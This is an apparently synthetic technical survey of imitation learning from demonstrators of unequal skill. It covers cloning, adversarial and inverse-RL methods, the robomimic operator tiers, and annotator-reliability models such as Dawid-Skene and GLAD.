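# Estimating demonstrator skill to learn from heterogeneous and noisy demonstrations

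## Learning one policy from demonstrators of unequal skill

Imitation learning trains a system to perform a task from recordings of people or programs performing it. Engineers use it for tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify, such as driving a car or pushing a peg into a hole. Most methods assume that every recording came from an expert, but this is rarely true of large collections. Experts are scarce and expensive, so the people who build these collections tend to recruit a mix of experts and amateurs, as Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019) point out in *VILD*. One response is to estimate each contributor's skill and weight their recordings accordingly. Usually nobody has measured that skill, so it has to be estimated from the same recordings that the system is learning from.

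### States, actions and trajectories

At each time step, the system observes a state $s$ (such as a car's position and speed) and takes an action $a$ (such as braking). The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstrator is a person or program that supplies trajectories.

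A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives the rewards and improves by trial and error, while in imitation learning it receives only trajectories. A skilled demonstrator earns a high return, but an imitation learner can't calculate that return without the rewards.

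### Three ways to imitate

Behavioral cloning is ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the label. Given a dataset $D$ of state-action pairs, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

which is small when the policy puts high probability on what the demonstrators did. Cloning needs nothing but the file of recordings. Its weakness is compounding error. Training fits one step at a time, so a small mistake can carry the policy into a state that no demonstrator visited, where its next choice is little better than a guess. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observe that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data for this reason.

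Their own method, GAIL, is the standard form of adversarial imitation. It works on the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, again with later steps discounted. A classifier $D(s,a)$ outputs the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the demonstrations. In the notation of *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016), the objective is

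$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the learner's policy, a measure of how random it is. Training alternates between two updates. One improves the classifier; the other uses reinforcement learning to move the policy toward pairs that the classifier labels as demonstrated. Leaving the entropy term aside, the classifier drops to chance only when the two occupancy measures coincide. All this requires letting a half-trained policy act, in a simulator or in the world, which cloning does not.

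Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior, and a policy then follows from the reward. The problem has too many answers: a reward of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by describing each trajectory $\tau$ with a vector of feature counts $f_\tau$ (miles of interstate, number of left turns) and choosing the most random distribution over trajectories whose average counts match the data. Where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

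$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability grows exponentially with reward. For environments with random outcomes, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a later version that counts only the randomness in the choice of actions, because the original is biased toward actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

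Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On withheld trips, its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The model allows for drivers sometimes taking a poor turn, but it uses one set of learned weights for all 25 drivers, so it cannot represent one driver being better than another.

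### Why a pooled dataset teaches the average

Suppose a car is approaching a blind junction, where braking is the better action and coasting is the worse. Ana brakes 90% of the time and Ben 50%, and they supply equally many recordings. In the pooled data, 70% of the actions are braking. If the cloned policy brakes with probability $p$, its loss is

$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The policy is better than Ben and worse than Ana, and collecting more data from the same two people only brings it closer to 0.7. If Ben supplies three times as many recordings as Ana, the answer falls to 0.6. The volume of data sets each person's influence and skill plays no part. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give a slightly larger example with the same outcome: one demonstrator picks the best action with probability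 0.8, another with 0.4, and cloning settles on 0.6.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. If every expert is equally likely to label every input, a model trained to minimize this loss cannot beat the best of the experts behind its data. The trained model's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest.

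Switching to another imitation method does not help. Adversarial imitation on pooled data trains the learner to match the pooled occupancy measure. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a learner that matches it perfectly earns the demonstrators' average return, weighted by how much data each supplied. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) prove the same result for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, for the case where all demonstrators supply equally many trajectories. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that the learner does worse than this average in practice, because amateurs and experts reach very different states, which often makes training unstable.

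A simpler approach is to always take the policy's most probable action, and any method that estimates skill has to compete with it. A policy that brakes with probability 0.7 would then brake every time and beat Ana. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely output, amounts to a majority vote among the experts. They tested this by training transformers on human chess games, capping the rating of the players in the training data. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap, which they attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games.

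So does anyone need to estimate skill at all? That depends on why the weaker demonstrators go wrong.

### The Boltzmann choice model

The usual way to describe an imperfect decision-maker is the Boltzmann model, which psychologists and economists used well before roboticists did:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(s,a)).$$

The parameter $\beta \ge 0$, called the precision or inverse temperature, sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. With two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the demonstrator picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. For $\Delta = 1$, this is 50% at $\beta = 0$, about 73% at $\beta = 1$, about 90% at $\beta = 2.2$ and over 99% at $\beta = 5$. Ana's precision is therefore about 2.2, and Ben's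 is zero.

The model predicts that mistakes are more frequent when they lose less reward, because the probability approaches one half as $\Delta$ shrinks. $\beta$ enters the formula only through its product with the reward, so doubling every reward and halving every $\beta$ leaves the behavior unchanged. A precision of 2.2 is therefore informative only when compared with another demonstrator's precision under the same reward.

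In a task with many steps, the immediate reward doesn't reliably show how good an action is, so modelers replace it with $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. How $Q$ is defined and used affects the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first turn. If drivers choose turn by turn in proportion to $\exp(Q)$, with $Q$ the value of the best continuation, the separate route gets 50% of the traffic and the other two get 25% each. Their own model applies the exponential to whole trajectories, so each route gets a third. Beliaev and Pedarsani use a "soft" $Q$ that includes the value of keeping options open. In their formulation, standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which every demonstrator has $\beta = 1$ and pursues the true reward.

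### Random error, wrong aims and different styles

Ben may want exactly what Ana wants, but his actions contain random errors. Under the Boltzmann model with the true reward, random error can lower the probability of choosing the better of two actions to one half, but no further. The most common action in a large enough pool is then the right one, as long as at least one demonstrator has a precision above zero, so a majority vote works without knowing who is skilled. A skill estimate reduces the amount of data needed. Ben's recordings contain no information about whether to brake, however many there are, and in a small dataset his random choices can outvote Ana's by chance.

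Now add Cleo, who brakes only 10% of the time because she cares more about arriving early than about the junction. No value of $\beta \ge 0$ reproduces her behavior under the true reward. She has a systematically wrong aim. Beliaev and Pedarsani represent this by giving each demonstrator $i$ a perceived reward $r + \epsilon_i$, so that

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\,(r(s,a)+\epsilon_i(s,a))\big)$$

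in the one-step case. They call the deviation $\epsilon_i$ a matter of accuracy and $\beta_i$ a matter of precision. If Cleo perceives coasting as better by 1, a precision of 2.2 produces her 10%. Raising her precision makes her worse, because she then pursues the wrong aim more reliably. Consistency and skill are different things, and a method that measures only consistency will rate Cleo as highly as Ana.

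Majority voting also fails when demonstrators have the wrong aim. If one demonstrator like Ana is pooled with two like Cleo, braking makes up about 37% of the actions, so the most common action is coasting. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the same pool would also favor coasting, inferring a reward about 0.55 higher for it than for braking. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy term lets the model account for suboptimal actions as random mistakes, but Cleo's are not random. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make handling such structured suboptimality a separate requirement when they compare methods, and they mark several well-known methods as unable to meet it.

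Demonstrators can also behave differently while being equally skilled. For example, one driver may always pass an obstacle in the middle of a wide road on the left and another always on the right, both safely. Tangkaratt and colleagues use the term "diverse demonstrations" only for equally good behavior like this, and "diverse-quality demonstrations" when the quality differs too. Averaging can still cause a crash in this case. If the policy outputs a steering angle from a single bell curve of fixed width, cloning centers the curve midway between left and right, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. A policy that can represent two separate peaks solves this problem. Down-weighting one of the drivers would also avoid the collision, but it would discard good data.

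A demonstrator's style and a wrong aim look alike in the recordings, because both are consistent departures from what other demonstrators do. They differ only in whether they lower the return, which the learner does not observe.

### What a method may know

Since the actions alone leave so much open, methods in this field differ mainly in what else they have to work with.

- Demonstrator identity is a label saying who supplied each trajectory. It is often free: a chess database lists who played each game even if it omits their ratings. With identities, the data on the junction split into one person who brakes 90% of the time and two who brake 10% of the time, where the pool showed only 37%. The split does not reveal which group is right. ILEED, the method that Beliaev and colleagues propose, uses this information and nothing else beyond the recordings.
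- A few quality labels come from an expert, who either scores a small part of the data or contributes a handful of demonstrations known to be good. Even one label on a Cleo trajectory would help with the junction. Tangkaratt and colleagues warn that in practice such information can be scarce or noisy, and that methods relying on it then perform poorly.
- Rankings give an order without a scale. An expert judges that one trajectory is better than another and need not say by how much.
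- Access to the environment lets the learner act and see which states follow. This addresses compounding error, but it says nothing about quality unless rewards come with it. Beliaev and colleagues sort the rival methods along these lines: some need the reward signal, some need a simulator, and cloning needs neither.
- With no extra information, the method has one anonymous pile of trajectories, and something else has to break the tie between good and bad. Often it is the assumption that good data outnumber bad, which Pan and colleagues identify in earlier work on robust imitation. They also list an adversarial method, UID-GAIL, that does without both this assumption and quality labels, using the learner's own current behavior as a point of comparison; it does need the environment.

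Many methods combine several of these. Pan and colleagues use identities to separate two kinds of behavior, then use the environment to refine the result. They still have to query an expert at least once to learn which kind is good.

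## Differences in operator skill in crowdsourced robot data

To teach a robot arm by imitation, engineers need recordings of the arm doing the task. A person, called the operator, makes these recordings by steering the arm, which is known as teleoperation. Large collections need many operators, and some steer much better than others.

### Steering a robot arm with a phone

*RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early platform for crowdsourcing such recordings. A remote worker watches a simulated arm on live video through a website and controls it by moving an iPhone through the air. The phone tracks its position and orientation and sends them to a server, which calculates where the gripper should go, which joint angles would put it there and how fast to turn each joint. The phone vibrates when the arm touches something.

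Remote contractors made 3,224 attempts at two tasks, sorting objects into bins and fitting nuts onto pegs. The team kept the 2,218 successful attempts and dropped the other 31%. Keeping only successes is a sensible way to build a training set, but it discards each person's failure rate, which is probably the simplest measure of skill. The remaining evidence of skill is how people succeeded, especially how long they took.

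Completion time also depends on the interface and the network connection. Eight students tried the bin task with four interfaces and took 151 seconds on average with a keyboard, 113 with a 3D mouse, 90 with the phone and 79 with a virtual-reality controller. In another test, users in California took 24 to 28 seconds longer when the server was in China than when it was in Oregon. Completion times therefore compare operators fairly only if they use the same equipment and have similar connections.

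A year later, Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk*, moved the platform to three physical arms. In one week, 54 people recorded 2,144 demonstrations totaling 111 hours. Each person had a five-minute tutorial and a supervised first hour, and could then work unsupervised. The system recorded images from a front camera and an overhead depth camera at 30 frames a second, and the arm's joint and gripper readings about 100 times a second.

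Average completion times varied widely between people on two of the three tasks, finding objects in a cluttered bin and flattening laundry. Most people used the full five minutes on the third task, building the tallest possible tower of cups and bowls, so completion time doesn't indicate skill on that task.

Operators also got faster with practice. They moved the phone about as much as before but rotated it more, which the team interpreted as more dexterous control. A single skill score per person therefore averages their early attempts with their later, more practiced ones. On the laundry task, newcomers got only hand towels while experienced operators got jeans and T-shirts, so an operator's times reflect both growing skill and harder items. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes giving operators feedback on each episode during collection. If that works, early and late recordings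 by the same person will differ even more.

Behavioral cloning failed on the whole laundry dataset, and the team attributed the failure to the diversity of the demonstrations. It had some success on a narrower set of segments, in which the arm moves to a corner of the towel and lifts it. Skill and strategy both varied across the full dataset, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the failure came from unskilled operators.

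### Operator differences in newer collections

In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) asked five older adults at a retirement facility to show a robot arm how to open a microwave. The four who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. After 30 minutes of practice with a 3D mouse and a virtual-reality controller, each of the five participants gave 15 to 20 demonstrations. Sojib and colleagues describe expert recordings as typically smooth, while those of non-experts contain long pauses, abrupt or oscillating movements, and repeated attempts at the same step.

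*Learning Where it Matters* (2026) compares a novice with an expert on contact-rich real-robot tasks. The novice's trajectories were longer, and this difference affected the success rates of the trained policies.

Some differences between operators have no obvious connection to skill. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), which presents a portable teleoperation system, reports that each participant brought the robot's two arms together in a different zone, even when the task and environment were the same. The paper treats this variety as useful. The zone also shifted for a single user when the equipment was moved to another location, largely because the new placement changed the user's posture.

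### The robomimic multi-human data

Several studies of demonstrator skill use the same human recordings, from a benchmark called robomimic that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Its multi-human part covers four simulated tasks:

- Lift: pick up a small cube.
- Can: move a soda can from a large bin into a smaller one.
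- Square: pick up a square nut and place it on a rod, which takes more precision.
- Transport: use two arms to move a hammer from a closed container to a bin on another shelf, handing it over on the way.

Each task has 300 demonstrations. For each of the first three, six operators recorded 50 demonstrations apiece through RoboTurk, working tens to several thousand miles from the server. Transport needs two people at once, so its demonstrations come from six pairings of operators, with 50 from each pairing.

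The six operators are divided into three tiers, with two people in each. Mandlekar and colleagues describe the "better" pair as experienced, the "okay" pair as adequate and the "worse" pair as inexperienced, but they don't mention a test used to assign these labels. Each recording is labeled with its operator's tier, so a clumsy recording by a "better" operator still counts as "better".

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CuraEval*, a study of automatic methods for choosing demonstrations, that all the demonstrations succeed. Every Square recording, for example, ends with the nut on the rod. Success labels therefore cannot distinguish the tiers, and estimating skill from these data requires detecting fairly subtle differences.

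### What separates the tiers

Duration is the clearest difference. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so an average Square demonstration lasts about 9 seconds for the Better operators, 13 for the Okay and 18 for the Worse. The Worse operators are also much less consistent, with a standard deviation in Square demonstration length of 150 steps, compared with 46 for the Better. Sorting by length would put some recordings in the wrong tier because the ranges overlap: one standard deviation below the Worse average is 207 steps, and one above the Better average is 231.

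Longer recordings could come from fumbling or from slow movement. Mandlekar and colleagues mention missed grasps and noisy motion as typical signs of low proficiency. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the Worse operators still took 1.74 times as long to get from grasp to success in Square demonstrations that needed only a single grasp, so they were slower even when they dropped nothing.

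Trained policies reproduce these habits. Over the same stretch, policies trained on the Worse demonstrations took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the Better ones. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) found in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* that policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length.

### Training on one tier at a time

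Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies on each tier separately, with 100 demonstrations per tier. The table gives success rates for plain behavioral cloning, which uses only the current state, and for a recurrent version that uses a history of up to ten steps.

| Task and measure | Better | Okay | Worse | All three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can: mean length (steps) | 143 | 181 | 304 | 209 |
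| Can: plain cloning | 83.3% | 72.0% | 56.7% | 86.0% |
| Can: recurrent cloning | 99.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Square: mean length (steps) | 185 | 265 | 357 | 269 |
| Square: plain cloning | 58.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 52.7% |
| Square: recurrent cloning | 66.0% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 78.0% |

Success rates fall from Better to Okay to Worse, except on Lift with recurrent cloning, where policies trained on any tier succeed in every trial. The size of the gap depends on the task and the policy. On Can, policies with memory nearly close it. On Square it stays large, and policies trained on the Okay operators' data perform much closer to the Worse tier than to the Better one, although the Okay recordings are about midway in length. Recording length therefore ranks the tiers correctly but doesn't measure how useful each is for training.

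These figures somewhat overstate performance because each run is scored at its best point in training, measured on 50 trials. The table averages three runs. Guo and colleagues scored only the final policy, over 24 runs, and still found a gap of about the same size on Square with recurrent cloning, with 55% for Better and 35% for Worse.

Much of that gap comes from policies that complete the task after the time limit. In Robomimic, a Square trial counts as failed if it runs past 25 seconds. When Guo and colleagues extended the limit to 100 seconds, the success rate rose to 52% for the Worse policies and 57% for the Better ones, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 5. On Can, the longer limit removed much less of the difference.

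### More data or better data

On Square, recurrent cloning reached 78.0% with all three tiers and only 66.0% with the best tier alone. But the full set has 300 demonstrations and the Better set has 100, so the comparison changes both the amount of data and its quality. The last column of the table is therefore weak evidence that skill doesn't matter. Plain cloning fell from 58.7% with the best tier to 52.7% with all three, despite getting three times as much data.

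The 2021 study's experiment on dataset size provides a fairer comparison. With half of the multi-human set, or 150 demonstrations drawn evenly from the six operators, recurrent cloning succeeded 60.7% of the time on Square. Its success rate was about five points higher with the 100 Better demonstrations, despite using two-thirds as much data. Three runs on each side are too few to measure the margin precisely, but the result suggests that the 78.0% came from the quantity of data.

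Guo and colleagues measured the trade-off directly, by training on sets of equal size with different shares of Worse demonstrations. For a set of $N$ demonstrations of which a share $p$ are Worse, they modeled the success rate $q$ as

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a_p + b\ln N,$$

with the same slope $b$ for every share. The data multiple

$$k(p) = \exp\left(\frac{a_0-a_p}{b}\right)$$

is then how many times as many demonstrations the mixed set needs to match an all-Better set. On Square, with the 25-second limit, $k(1)$ is 1.55, so about 62 Worse demonstrations do the work of 40 Better ones. They also take nearly twice as long each to record. Hiring the Worse operators instead would save money only if they earned less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay.

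If demonstrations were as useful in a mixed set as in a uniform one, a half-and-half set would need 1.22 times as many as an all-Better set, but the actual set needed 13% more than that. With 100 demonstrations and the 100-second limit, the half-and-half policies scored 47%, below the 52% of the all-Worse policies.

Pooling demonstrations may hurt policies partly for reasons that have little to do with skill, since two good operators who work differently can be harder to imitate than one. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one Better operator clearly outperformed a policy trained on both Better operators together. The difference was 0.60 in log-odds, equivalent to raising the success rate from 50% to about 65%.

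Slow operators also get extra influence by default. Robomimic's training code draws short sequences from all the recordings, so longer demonstrations are sampled more often. In the half-and-half set, the Worse operators supply 66% of the training sequences. Sampling every demonstration equally often removes that imbalance, but Guo and colleagues found that pooling the operators' data still hurt performance about as much.

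Adding weaker data can still help. By their estimate, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helps about as much as adding 18 Better ones. Discarding Worse demonstrations that have already been recorded would therefore hurt performance, at least with recurrent cloning on this task. A method that estimates skill has to beat training on all the data, which is harder here than beating training on the best tier alone.

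### Which operator labels survive

Methods based on identity require a record of who made each recording. Robomimic includes enough information for Guo and colleagues to have separated the two operators within each tier. Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on these data. On the Transport task, a label can at best identify a pair of operators, so a weak recording could be the fault of either.

Tier labels alone would be too coarse to show the difference between the two Better operators, which mattered for pooling. Layman2, which Sojib and colleagues use, contains Can and Square demonstrations from 15 non-experts and follows robomimic's three quality levels. Those levels are useful for checking a skill estimate, but a method that takes them as input already has most of the information it is supposed to estimate.

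DROID, a large robot dataset, also pools recordings from many operators. ILEED can work on a collection like this only if each trajectory is still labeled with its operator. Merging or converting the files can remove these labels.

Knowing who recorded each demonstration may not help separate good demonstrations from bad ones. For Can-Paired, a separate robomimic dataset, one experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one deliberately tossing it out of reach. A recurrent cloning policy trained on all 200 demonstrations succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for one trained on 100 good demonstrations from a single proficient operator. A method that assigns one skill level to each person would give the good and bad demonstrations in Can-Paired the same weight, because the same person recorded them all.

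## Estimating annotator reliability from unlabeled answers

Medical statisticians studied a simpler version of this problem, in which several clinicians give conflicting answers about the same fact for a patient and nobody knows which is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from the answers alone. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), a study co-authored by Skene, ten anaesthetists judged fitness for surgery from the data of 200 patients. The study estimated each patient's true category by maximum likelihood and then placed the anaesthetists on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

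Other researchers later applied the same idea to image labels, and ILEED carries it over to demonstrations.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Suppose each of $N$ items has an unobserved true label, one of $K$ categories. Annotator $j$ gives item $i$ the label $y_{ij}$. The model has a prior $p_k$, the share of items whose true label is $k$, and a confusion matrix $c^{(j)}$ for each annotator. The entry $c^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $l$ when the true label is $k$, so the diagonal entries are the probabilities of correct answers and each other entry is the probability of a particular mistake.

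A full matrix can represent an annotator's habitual errors, which a single error rate cannot. *BayesPath* (2026) applies the model to an AI agent that examines microscope slides and gives one answer per view of each slide. Without any true labels, the method recovered the agent's main misreadings, such as taking heart tissue for muscle. However, a full matrix requires many parameters, with $K(K-1)$ per annotator, or 200 in total for ten annotators and five categories. The simpler "one-coin" version gives each annotator a single accuracy.

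The key assumption is conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer gives no further information about another's. The probability of all the answers to an item, given that label, is therefore a product of matrix entries.

If we knew the true labels, we could fill in the matrices by counting. If we knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give us the probable true labels. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two. The E-step computes the probability $\mu_{ik}$ that item $i$ has true label $k$:

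$$\mu_{ik} = \frac{p_k \prod_j c^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} p_{m} \prod_j c^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The M-step then counts, treating an item with $\mu_{ik} = 0.8$ as eight tenths of an item of category $k$:

$$c^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i \mu_{ik}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i \mu_{ik}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_{ik}.$$

The sums for annotator $j$ include only the items that annotator labeled, so no annotator has to label every item. No round lowers the likelihood of the observed answers, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that the 1979 method was introduced without a result showing when the answers uniquely determine the reliabilities.

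### An example with three annotators

Three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the same for both answers, and yes and no are equally common. On one item they vote yes, no, no. If the true answer is yes, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If it is no, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The even prior cancels, and the E-step gives

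$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.144}{0.144+0.036} = 0.8.$$

The reliable annotator's answer therefore outweighs the majority's. Over many items, majority voting among these three would be right 79% of the time, while the first annotator alone would be right 90% of the time.

Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a weighted vote, in which an annotator with accuracy $a$ has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The first annotator has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.41, so outvoting her would take six people with an accuracy of 0.6. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. Someone who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, and their answers are as useful as hers once we know to reverse them.

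This E-step used the true accuracies, but EM has to estimate them. In the one-coin version with unlimited data, scoring each annotator against the majority vote gives initial estimates of 0.82, 0.76 and 0.76. The weaker annotators look too good because their own votes help form the majority. After five rounds the estimates are 0.77, 0.65 and 0.65, and the first annotator's vote doesn't outweigh the other two combined until after the sixth. The estimates then move slowly toward the true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure".

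Real annotators also violate the independence assumption. If two weak annotators tend to make the same mistakes on the same items, EM counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and overestimates the reliability of both. Reliability can also change. RoboTurk's operators improved with practice. For language models used as annotators, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that small changes, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A confusion matrix estimated under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another.

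A few trusted labels can stabilize EM. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the answers of only two language-model classifiers, so there is no majority when they disagree. It sets EM's starting values from 400 human-labeled items and adds a prior that favors accurate annotators.

### Adding item difficulty

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that all items with the same true label are equally hard, so an annotator who happens to be assigned harder items will look unskilled. RoboTurk's experienced operators would look unskilled for the same reason if we judged them by their times on the harder laundry.

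GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each annotator an ability $\alpha_j$ and each item an inverse difficulty $b_i > 0$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(y_{ij} = z_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j b_i}},$$

where $z_i$ is the true label. This has the same form as the Boltzmann model with two actions. Ability takes the place of the precision, and inverse difficulty takes the place of the reward gap $\Delta$. Even a good annotator is therefore close to guessing on a very hard item. As with precision and reward, only the product matters, so GLAD needs priors to fix the scale.

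Ability in GLAD, however, can be negative. A negative value describes somebody who can tell the categories apart but gives the wrong answer, through malice or misunderstanding. When Whitehill and colleagues added artificial labelers of this kind to real data, GLAD detected them and reversed their answers, while the accuracy of majority voting fell steeply. The Boltzmann model with $\beta \ge 0$ has no equivalent of negative ability, so it could not represent Cleo, the driver who prefers to coast.

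In a simulation with 50 labelers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labelers as 25 to 1, but with that ratio majority voting would almost never be wrong. The error rates would make sense if the ratio was reversed, with about two good labelers among 50, which would strongly favor any method that identifies experts.

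The gain on real data was smaller. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed genuine enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs, while majority voting matched them on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs.

### Learning a classifier at the same time

Dawid-Skene and GLAD use only the annotators' answers. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu et al., 2010) also uses the items themselves. Its setting is medical imaging, where a biopsy would reveal whether a lesion is cancerous but is expensive and invasive, so developers train software on the opinions of several radiologists.

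Their "two-coin" model describes each radiologist by a sensitivity $\alpha_j$, the probability of answering "cancer" when there is cancer, and a specificity $\beta_j$, the probability of answering "no cancer" when there is none. (These symbols are unrelated to GLAD's ability and the Boltzmann precision.) This is the Dawid-Skene matrix for two categories. What is new is that a classifier replaces the fixed prior. It looks at the features of lesion $i$ and outputs a probability $p_i$ of cancer, and the E-step becomes

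$$\mu_i = \frac{A_i\,p_i}{A_i\,p_i + B_i\,(1-p_i)},$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the probabilities of the radiologists' answers with and without cancer. The M-step updates the sensitivities and specificities by counting, and retrains the classifier with the $\mu_i$ as soft labels.

In the example above, the votes gave odds of 4 to 1 in favor of yes. If the classifier assigns yes a 20% probability based on the item's features, its odds of 1 to 4 cancel the votes and the posterior falls to 0.5. The classifier acts as one more annotator that has learned from the others' answers on similar items.

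Raykar and colleagues tested this on 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results and five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random cancer above a random harmless region. Their method scored 0.913, compared with 0.882 for training on the majority vote and 0.915 for training on the biopsies. Learning everything jointly also helped. A version that estimated the labels first and then trained the classifier scored 0.884, compared with 0.905 for the joint method in the same test. However, the simulated radiologists followed the two-coin model exactly, so these results don't show how well the method works when its assumptions are wrong. On 75 breast lesions with four real radiologists, the joint method scored 0.879 and majority voting 0.828.

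The paper also covers numerical answers, such as the diameter of a growth, which are closer to a robot's continuous actions. Each annotator reports the true value plus bell-curve noise with inverse variance $\lambda_j$. (Statisticians call this precision as well, but it isn't the Boltzmann parameter.) Without item features, the algorithm alternates between

$$\hat y_i = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j y_{ij}}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\lambda_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_{ij}-\hat y_i)^2.$$

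In one of their examples, three annotators have inverse variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which give them weights of about 1%, 9% and 90%. The error variance is 12.3 for a plain average of the three answers, 1.0 for the best annotator alone, and 0.90 for the weighted average. With the right weights, a pool that includes poor annotators can be slightly more accurate than its best member. Methods like ILEED are meant to achieve the same with demonstrators.

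### Several skills and different biases

People are often good at one part of a task and bad at another. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, represent each image by a short vector of features $x_i$ and each annotator by a vector of weights $w_j$ and a threshold $\tau_j$. The probability of a yes is

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \Phi\big(\langle w_j, x_i\rangle - \tau_j\big),$$

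where $\langle w_j, x_i\rangle$ is the inner product and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The direction of $w_j$ shows which features the annotator pays attention to and its length shows how consistently. The threshold is their bias: a high one means that they need strong evidence before saying yes. Nobody supplies the features. The algorithm infers $x_i$, $w_j$ and $\tau_j$ together from the yes and no answers.

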